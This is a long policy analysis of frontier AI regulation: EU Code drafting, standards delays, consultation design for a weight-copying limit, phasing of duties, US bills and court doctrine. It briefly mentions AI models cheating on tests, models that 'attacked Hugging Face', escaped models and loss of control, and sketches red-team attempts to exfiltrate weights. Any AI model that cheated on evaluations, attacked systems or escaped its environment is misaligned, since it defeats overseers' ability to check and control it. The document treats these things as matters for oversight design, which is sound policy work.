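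The wording on safety changed in several directions:

| Provision | First draft | Final Code | Easier to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Measures "proportional" to the risk | A security goal that the company sets, and a list of measures that it must follow or justify replacing | Yes, but the second draft was clearer |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
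| Evidence from model tests | "High scientific rigour" | At least five random samples from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks | Yes |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before release | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Equally easy, but weaker |

For weight security, the chairs began by asking commenters which standards should apply. In response to feedback that the measures should be more concrete, the second draft required protection in line with the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders. METR used the same level as the minimum in its sample *Safety and Security Framework*, so developers could evidently have done the same in theirs. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) cites the RAND report only as an example of guidance a company can compare its measures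 with. An inspector can still check a company against the Code's list of measures, but can't fail it just for falling below RAND's third level.

The second draft also proposed key performance indicators (KPIs) as measures of success. One was the percentage of copies of unreleased weights that had the required protections, with a target of 100%. An inspector with a complete register of copies could have calculated it. Another was whether outside assessors got access to a released model within 30 days of asking. The chairs dropped every KPI from the third draft, told readers not to expect any in the final Code, and wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

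The chairs were right to delete some of the KPIs. Under one, a company succeeded if its assessment of its own framework came out positive, which would have rewarded lenient assessments. But the chairs could have deleted that KPI and kept the one for the percentage of protected copies.

The five random samples help an inspector, who can read what a model wrote instead of relying on a score. But if a model cheated in 10% of its attempts at a test, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of those attempts, so the AI Office would have to use its right to ask for more.

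IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups largely called the final Code too restrictive, while safety advocates and civil society thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Complaints from both sides don't show that a text is well balanced, because each side has a reason to complain whatever the result. The changes in the table are better evidence, and they suggest that comments asking for clarity had an effect and that the companies also won some important concessions.

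### Standards that came late, and guidance that binds nobody

The EU's standards bodies had more time than the Code's drafters and still missed their deadline. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organizations of 34 countries, for standards to support the AI Act. Many of these were for high-risk uses of AI rather than for frontier models. The standards were due in August 2025, but that spring the two bodies said they would not be ready until 2026, according to Euronews. In October 2025 the bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional measures, which included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

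Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, requirements that no existing international standard covered, and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse committees in the history of European standards. The faster procedure cut the number of publication stages. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

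Campaigners say the slow process did not produce balanced committees either. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the committees as heavily skewed toward the technology industry. Someone who complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standardization process had asked the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and the range of its experts. Sending an expert to meetings for three years costs far more than writing a comment, so a long process can favor large companies even more than a rushed one.

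The US government has mostly consulted on voluntary guidance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published draft guidelines on managing misuse of powerful models in July 2024, took comments for about six weeks, and released a revised draft for more comments in January 2025. In January 2026 it asked the public how to make AI agents secure. Section 553 does not require notice and comment for voluntary guidance, so CAISI has no duty to respond to the comments it receives. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have kept CAISI's guidelines voluntary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

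Developers have less reason to fight over the wording of voluntary guidance, so they may be more candid about what they can measure. But because the guidance can't be enforced, they also have less reason to read it closely for loopholes. A regulator that later turned it into a rule would therefore need to consult again.

### Whose comments change rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules from four American agencies and almost 1,700 comments on them. Businesses and their associations sent about 57% of the comments and public interest groups about 6%. The researchers recorded whether each comment asked for more or less regulation, then compared the proposed rules with the final ones. The rules tended to move in the direction businesses wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The researchers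 found no similar influence for other commenters.

These were everyday rules that attracted little public attention, whereas frontier AI attracts a great deal. The method also can't separate pressure from information. If an agency fixed a proposal because businesses correctly pointed out that it was impractical, the study would count the change as business influence.

Influence on a rule starts before the formal comment period. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had on average 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did before the agency published a proposal. Counting comments therefore understates the imbalance. The EU's workshops for model developers were at least official, and outsiders knew about them.

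Legislatures are even less constrained, because they don't have to explain what they delete. New York's RAISE Act initially required outside evaluation of models. The signed text left out that requirement after fierce opposition, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) recounts.

Consulting developers risks capture, because companies that help write the criteria may choose ones they already meet. But developers hold most of the technical knowledge, and the usual argument for including them is that a regulator that kept them out would write rules like the 30-day limit, which would delay every release. This doesn't justify private access, since a developer can explain in public that it has to copy weights to its servers, and can give the regulator the confidential details in writing. Publishing the minutes of every meeting would cost a regulator almost nothing.

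Asking for evidence helps even more. An inspector can compare "Our transfers exceeded this limit on 14 days last quarter" with the logs, whereas a regulator can neither check nor use an opinion such as "This limit would stifle innovation." Evidence of this kind is equally useful from Google or a two-person charity. The charity will seldom have such data, though, so the regulator should pay independent engineers to examine the developers' figures and cover the costs of groups that could not otherwise take part.

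### A consultation plan for one criterion

The 30-day limit on copying weights would be a good candidate for a full consultation because it is precise and useful but unworkable as written. All the figures in this plan are illustrative.

| Stage | Days | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 45 | Publishes four questions and requests records |
| Drafting | 30 | Writes a draft and gives reasons for each figure |
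| Comments | 60 | Takes written comments and publishes minutes of all meetings |
| Trial | 90 | Sends two teams of inspectors to five developers |
| Response | 30 | Answers the comments and revises the text |
| Last check | 30 | Takes comments on the changes only |

The total is 285 days, almost exactly as long as the EU took to get from its opening meeting to the final Code. That is a long time for one criterion, and the FRONTIER Act would allow only 180 days for its minimum requirements. But a regulator could consult on a dozen criteria at once and test them on the same visits.

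The regulator would begin with these questions:

Suppose a draft criterion says that no more than 1/720 of a model's weights may leave a developer's storage systems in one hour. Before it binds, the drafters could ask developers how often they exceeded that limit in the past 90 days and where the weights went. They could also ask what developers would have to buy or change to stay below the limit, and how many days this would add to a release. Two further questions are how someone could take the weights without exceeding the limit, and what an inspector would need to see to measure the outflow without relying on the developer's figures.

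For the first question, each developer would report how much data left its storage in each of the 2,160 hours and where it went. For the second, it would supply price quotes or estimates of staff time. The regulator would keep these records confidential but publish a summary, and it would give little weight to claims submitted without them. It would also send the third question to security firms and pay for each method that worked, since a developer that knew of a loophole might not disclose it.

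The answers would quickly reveal the problem with releases. The draft could then include an exception:

> The limit does not apply to encrypted transfers over a link that can reach only servers in the developer's register. Two named security officers shall approve each transfer in writing before it begins.

This exception creates a new way to steal the weights, because a thief could add a server to the register. The trial would have to cover this attack.

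During the trial, the regulator would prepare 12 cases at each of the five developers, 60 in all. A separate team would plant a fault in half of them, such as an unregistered server on the exempt link or a dummy copy of the weights that the register omits. The two teams of inspectors would judge every case without talking to each other. Without planted faults, two careless teams could agree perfectly by passing everything. The regulator would promise not to fine anyone for what the trial uncovered, but developers would have to repair any real fault at once.

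The regulator would then publish an answer to every significant comment, grouping those that made the same point. Two entries might look like this:

> In comment 14, three developers and a cloud company said the limit would delay every release by a month. We accepted this comment because the transfer records confirm the delay, and the new exception covers transfers to registered servers. In comment 22, one developer asked us to allow one full copy to leave storage each day. We rejected this because, with the exception in place, no developer in the trial needed to send out more than 2% of a copy in a day.

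The second developer may still dislike the answer, but it can see which figure it would have to dispute.

Finally, the regulator needs a test for whether the criterion is ready, which it should publish before the trial so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results:

> The criterion is ready to bind if:
>
> (a) the two teams reach the same verdict in at least 59 of the 60 cases;
>
> (b) each team finds all 30 planted faults;
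>
> (c) no developer has to delay a release by more than two days to stay below the limit; and
>
> (d) after the last revision, the paid security firms have tried again and found no way to take the weights without breaking the rule.

Condition (a) applies the definition of a verifiable requirement directly. Even with one disagreement in 60 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 8%, so a regulator planning to impose large fines might want a longer trial. A team that finds all 30 planted faults probably misses fewer than 10% of similar ones. Both figures assume the cases are independent, which is optimistic when 12 of them come from the same company.

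The repair would depend on how the criterion failed. If the teams disagreed, the wording is probably unclear, and the regulator should ask both teams to explain their verdicts before redrafting the criterion. If releases were late, the limit or the exception needs to change. The regulator would then repeat the part of the trial that the criterion failed. If it failed again, the regulator should publish that result too and look for something else to measure.

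## In what order should duties start to bind, and how should they change?

If developers released 40 models a year, they would release about 31 during a 285-day consultation on a single criterion. Legislators have to decide which duties should bind developers in the meantime. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if a government waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave it no time to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "evidence dilemma", a term taken from an international scientific report on AI safety.

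Some invented figures show what the choice depends on. Suppose a rule costs developers $60 million a year. There is a 60% chance that it targets the right practice and a 40% chance that it achieves nothing, and two years of research would show which. If it targets the right practice, it lowers the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by *d*. Starting now instead of in two years costs $120 million and prevents this much expected damage:

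0.6 × 2 × *d* × $100 billion = *d* × $120 billion

The early start is worthwhile if *d* is more than 0.1 percentage points. This assumes the government drops a useless rule as soon as the research shows it is useless. If the government would keep the rule for another five years, the expected cost rises by 0.4 × 5 × $60 million, or $120 million, and *d* has to be more than 0.2 percentage points. An early start is therefore easier to justify when the government can repair its rules quickly.

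### Disclosure, then verification, then limits

Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report's "trust but verify" approach later shaped SB 53. Under this approach, developers would first disclose how they test and protect their models, and would report incidents to the government. Outside researchers and auditors would check these disclosures. Legislators could then use the results to decide where binding limits were needed.

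The best argument for requiring disclosure before limiting training or release is that developers hold most of the information a government needs to set a sensible limit. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use. A mistaken disclosure duty also does little damage, whereas a mistaken limit could keep a useful product off the market. Developers already produce most of the information for their own purposes, and they have to write an incident report only when they have an incident.

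Bommasani and colleagues would also start incident reporting with a short list of tightly defined harms, because broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones. Officials could widen the list after studying the first reports. California legislators expanded the state's data breach law in this way, extending it to more kinds of information as evidence of new threats appeared.

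The danger is that the first stage never ends. In the 1950s, studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies supported research organizations that would call for more studies. American cigarette packs did not have to carry a warning until 1966, and the first required warning was a single line.

Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of the same motives, and some people who commented on their draft objected that AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. But delay doesn't require bad faith. Evidence about the newest model is always incomplete, so anyone who wants to postpone a limit can reasonably ask for one more study. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the last word on governing advanced AI, but the law sets no date for deciding on binding limits. A legislature could write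 the next step into the first law:

> By January 1, 2029, the regulator shall publish binding limits for each risk named in this Act, or state what evidence is missing, who is collecting it and when it will be ready. If the regulator does neither, the limits in the schedule to this Act take effect.

The regulator could still decide to wait, but it would have to name the study it was waiting for.

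### Binding minimums now

The advocacy group ARI would start with minimum standards for safety frameworks and add detail over repeated reviews. The standards would draw on developers' published commitments, government analysis and independent research, so the regulator would not have to invent them.

ARI's strongest argument is that AI systems that do AI research could improve models too quickly for the regulator to keep up, and standards and examinations work only if it can. As developers hand more research to AI, people also oversee less of it, so a government has less time to start monitoring. If it only collects reports during that time, its information might be about models that are already obsolete.

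The California report also contains good evidence for this side. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security in the 1970s, but policymakers mostly responded to individual incidents, and the flaws became much harder to remove as the network grew. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues accept that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

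Early minimum requirements are weakest before the details are written, when no test defines a word such as "adequate". A minimum copied from current practice may also impose one company's methods on all the others.

Deciding the order duty by duty makes more sense than choosing one order for the whole law. The duty to disconnect test machines from the internet could bind at once, because inspectors can already check it. A pass mark for biological misuse should wait for a trial inspection. For automated AI research, nobody knows yet what a safe limit would be, and even ARI adds a special disclosure program for it. Developers would file quarterly figures, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output a person examined. They would also have to report any material change within four business days.

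### Four timetables on one scale

The table compares three frontier AI laws and bills with an older American law on reporting cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022. CIRCIA will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, but only after CISA has issued a rule. Months are counted from enactment or, for the EU, from August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force.

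| Month | Law | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | California's SB 53 | Duties and penalties begin |
| 6 | FRONTIER Act | Minimum rules for safety frameworks are due |
| 12 | FRONTIER Act | Developers must publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors |
| 12 | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 18 | FRONTIER Act | Very large developers must hire a verifier, if the first license comes in month 6 |
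| 24 | EU AI Act | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 25 | CIRCIA | CISA proposes its rule |
| 43 | CIRCIA | CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule |
| 55 | CIRCIA | CISA sends the final rule to the White House for review |

The EU gave developers a year to practice complying before the Commission could fine them. That helps a company that is trying to comply, but a company that ignored its duties faced no fine during the year. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face near the end of that year. The events that OpenAI asked METR to study ended on July 13, 2026, 20 days before the Commission's powers began. A company investigated for its conduct in those weeks could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for that conduct.

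Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier (IVO) within a year of the first license to an IVO with capacity to take them on. But the bill sets no deadline for that license, and the licensing standard is almost impossible to meet if officials read it literally, so the duty might never start. A fixed start date would solve this, with government examiners doing the work if no IVO were ready.

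Other parts of the bill have no start date and would presumably apply on enactment. Developers would have to publish a report with each new model, including any risk assessments made under a framework that would not be due for another year. The restriction on state laws would also apply at once. Khan identifies this timing as the main hazard in OpenAI's similar blueprint, because Congress could block working state laws before the federal system functions. Under the bill, states may not "adopt or enforce" laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. If a court decided that SB 53's duties were "new", developers in California might go up to a year without an enforceable duty to publish a framework.

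Something similar happened with tobacco, where weaker federal regulation overrode states' efforts to protect smokers. ARI would let compliance with federal law satisfy a state requirement only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects at least as well. A drafter could add the timing:

A state duty remains enforceable until a binding federal duty covers the same conduct and protects at least as well.

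### Could an agency consult properly in 180 days?

According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*, Congress gave the agency 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 to finish it. That is about seven times the 180 days the FRONTIER Act would allow. CISA took comments from April 4 to July 3, 2024. It missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

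Much of the difficulty lay in the definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) explains that Congress left CISA to define key terms such as "covered entity" and "covered cyber incident". Many commenters asked the agency to narrow the proposal, align it with other reporting rules and clarify key terms, according to MeriTalk. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA blamed the delay on the number of comments and its wish to streamline the rule. A lapse in government funding then postponed a series of public meetings, which more than 1,200 people attended in June 2026.

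Key details of the CIRCIA reporting rule were still uncertain in late September (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026). A week later, while the draft was still secret, the law firm Wiley advised companies to lobby the White House on which organizations and incidents the rule should cover (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, 2026). Nobody has to report anything under the law until the rule takes effect (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026).

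The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FRONTIER Act. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. The bill covers a handful of developers and defines a critical safety incident itself, so it should produce fewer disputes. But the EU's Code of Practice drew 427 submissions in its first consultation, even though few companies train frontier models. The bill's new Under Secretary would also start without the office and staff that CISA already had.

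A fast timetable might allow 30 days for drafting, 21 for White House review of the proposal, 45 for comments, 45 to answer them and revise the text, and 21 for a second review. That comes to 162 days, which would leave the Under Secretary 18 days to hire people, with no trial inspection. The licensing rules for IVOs and the criteria for substantial modifications would be due on the same day.

In 180 days, an agency could probably write a list of the facts that every framework must contain. It could not responsibly set a numerical limit that nobody had tried out. Congress could keep the 180-day deadline for the list and allow 18 months for pass marks. It could also prevent a repeat of CIRCIA by putting a temporary definition in the law itself:

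> Until the regulator's definition takes effect, an "incident" is any unapproved copying of model weights, or any connection by a model to a computer outside the model's assigned environment.

This definition would miss some serious incidents and include some trivial ones. But if the 2022 law had contained a similarly crude definition, CISA would have received more than four years of reports, which it could have used to write a better one.

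### Ways to change a rule

Legislators have several ways to let a rule change without passing a new law each time.

| Device | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set by regulation | Officials change the figure that brings a developer under the law | They may lack the power to move it in the direction needed |
| Scheduled review | The regulator must re-examine a rule by a certain date | It can finish the review and change nothing |
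| Guidance with a presumption of compliance | A developer that follows the guidance counts as compliant | Old guidance protects old practice |
| Approval of equivalent methods | A developer may use another safeguard if the regulator agrees | Private approvals can give each company a different rule |
| Standard incorporated by reference | The rule adopts a published technical standard | The rule keeps the old edition when the standard changes |
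| Floor that cannot fall | New standards must protect at least as well as old ones | Mistakes are hard to remove |
| Expiry date | The law or rule lapses unless someone renews it | Opponents only have to cause delay |
| Interim or emergency power | Officials act first and consult later | A temporary measure can last for years |

A power to update thresholds can fail if it works in only one direction, as it does in the FRONTIER Act. Officials must review the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations at least every two years, but they may only raise it. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same capability every year, officials could conclude at the first review that the threshold was four times too high and still have to leave it there until Congress acted. They also may only raise the bill's revenue and spending thresholds.

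Its defenders can say that it stops an agency from gradually extending its own reach to smaller companies. A lower limit on the threshold would prevent that too:

> The regulator may raise or lower the threshold by rule, but not below 10^25 operations. A change takes effect 180 days after publication.

Bommasani and colleagues go further and recommend that officials be able to replace training compute as the measure, since it may stop being useful. The EU has some of this flexibility. When the Commission designates a model, it can consider other evidence, including how many businesses use the model. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to dangerous models below the threshold.

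The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of its framework rules, but if each revision takes 285 days, the new rule rests on evidence that is more than nine months old. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that performance on hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, so it would double twice in that time. The regulator could shorten the delay by consulting in advance on a formula for updating the rule, such as moving the pass mark to a harder set of tasks once three models score above 90%. Khan warns that an agency revising binding rules still has to give reasons and take comments, but with a formula it could do most of that before the change was needed.

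A developer that follows an outdated official European standard keeps the presumption of compliance until officials withdraw or limit it. A presumption should therefore end when the regulator publishes evidence that the method no longer works. Approvals of equivalent methods also need an end date, and the regulator should publish the approvals so that competitors can use the same methods.

American agencies can write a technical standard into a rule by naming it, but the rule covers only the edition named. The agency has to amend the rule to adopt a new edition. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by having compliance auditors use "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". That wording doesn't need amending, but two auditors could disagree about what is generally accepted. Naming an edition and requiring a decision within 90 days on whether to adopt each new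 one would make updates slower but compliance easier to check.

ARI's floor would stop the regulator from lowering standards under pressure. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety science advanced, but could never reduce the public's safety margin. This would work well if the standard was right initially. But if the regulator had adopted the 30-day limit on copying model weights, which would delay every release by a month, any exception for releases would arguably reduce the margin, so a developer's competitor or a campaign group could challenge it. A floor should let the regulator correct a published error if outside experts confirm that it was one.

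ARI's whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with reviews of each function beforehand. Nine years gives verifiers and developers time to invest, but it is far too long to keep a bad pass mark. The expiry date also helps opponents of the law, because it would lapse without their having to do anything. Individual criteria could instead expire after two years, with the old version staying in force while the regulator considered a replacement.

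Emergency powers cover dangers that emerge between reviews. The FRONTIER Act sets no limit on how many times the Secretary of Commerce can renew a 90-day final order against a model. An order renewed seven times would last 720 days without public comment. The Secretary would have to publish each renewal, with redactions, and state what would end the order. A better rule would allow two renewals and then require the Secretary to propose an ordinary regulation if the same danger could arise with other models.

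### What American courts allow

A flexible rule is useful only if a court will enforce it. American law requires fair notice, which means people must be able to know what the law forbids before the government punishes them. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two television networks because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had tightened its policy after the broadcasts. An AI regulator would face the same objection if it decided in July that a safeguard released in March had been inadequate. It could avoid this by publishing new criteria with a start date and applying them only to conduct after that date.

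Courts can also strike down a law so vague that people have to guess at its meaning. They tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law. The FRONTIER Act's ten-year prison sentence is probably defensible against a vagueness challenge because a person would face it for willfully violating a written order that describes the restrictions, not for misjudging what "imminent catastrophic risk" means. A large fine for inadequate safeguards would be easier to attack if no rule explained "inadequate".

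Vague statutes have also become riskier for regulators since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law for 40 years, but judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Congress can still explicitly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, and a court then checks that the agency stayed within that power.

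The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification", so a court should give those criteria considerable weight. But the Act neither defines "loss of control" nor directs the Under Secretary to do so. If a developer disputed whether it had to report an escaped model, a judge would decide what the term means, perhaps years later. Drafters could largely solve this problem by adding "as the Under Secretary defines by rule".

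Two other decisions from 2024 make hasty rules riskier. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court paused a national plan against air pollution because the agency had probably not adequately answered a concern raised in comments. A regulator that skimped on its answers to comments to meet a 180-day deadline could lose the rule and have to start again. In *Corner Post*, the Court held that the usual six-year limit for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. A developer founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a rule from 2027, and the agency would need to have kept good records of its reasons.

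The law leaves room for private bodies to advise regulators. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company helps calculate how much carriers must pay, but the FCC makes the final decision. IVOs would be similarly safe from legal challenge if the government made every binding decision. A rule that automatically adopted each new edition of a private committee's standard would be more vulnerable, since nobody in government would have approved the change.

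### Handing examinations over in three phases

ARI would hand compliance checks, but not adequacy checks, to private verifiers in stages, separately for each kind of risk. For example, verifiers could be checking developers' defenses against the use of their models for hacking while the government alone still checked defenses against loss of control.

Before a field could move to the next stage, an official such as the Secretary of Commerce would have to certify, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited verifiers were available. The blueprint does not yet define those criteria. The tests in the last column are examples.

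| Phase | Who examines each developer | Test for entering the phase |
|---|---|---|
| One | The government | None, since the law starts here |
| Two | The government, and a verifier that the developer chooses | At least three independent verifiers are accredited, and each finds all of 29 planted faults |
| Three | A verifier that the developer chooses, and another that the government assigns | In phase two, the verifiers find all of 29 real faults that government examiners found |

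A verifier that finds 29 faults in a row probably misses fewer than 10% of faults. If government examiners find 12 real faults a year in a field, phase two has to last almost two and a half years to supply the 29 needed for the phase three test. If phase one takes two years, the field reaches phase three about halfway through the plan's nine-year life. Experts have no accepted way to measure the danger of loss of control, so nobody could yet plant a realistic fault in that field, and it would stay in phase one.

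Using two verifiers in phase three also helps expose a lenient one. Suppose the verifier chosen by the developer finds half of all faults, the one chosen by the government finds 80%, and they work independently. Out of 20 faults, both would find eight, the government's verifier alone would find another eight, the developer's verifier alone would find two, and both would miss two. The regulator could compare the eight with the two that only one verifier found and see which verifier to investigate. ARI proposes that any marked difference between two examinations trigger a review.

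The drawback is that investors may hesitate to fund a verification company whose market might never open. The FRONTIER Act would attract them sooner, because it would require very large developers to hire IVOs. But the government would then depend on private examiners before it could check their work. ARI accepts that a private market may never develop, and designed its plan to work without one. Khan doubts that a private system is necessary at first. She argues that, with about five leading developers, government examinations could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

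A field should also be able to move back:

> If a government examination finds a serious fault that both verifiers missed, the field returns to phase two until the verifiers pass the test for phase three again.

This clause works only if the government continues to examine some models itself. ARI would reserve a share of examinations for the government in every field and phase but does not say how large. With 40 releases a year, a quarter would give the government's examiners ten models a year in each field, while a tenth would give them four, which is probably too few to keep their skills current.
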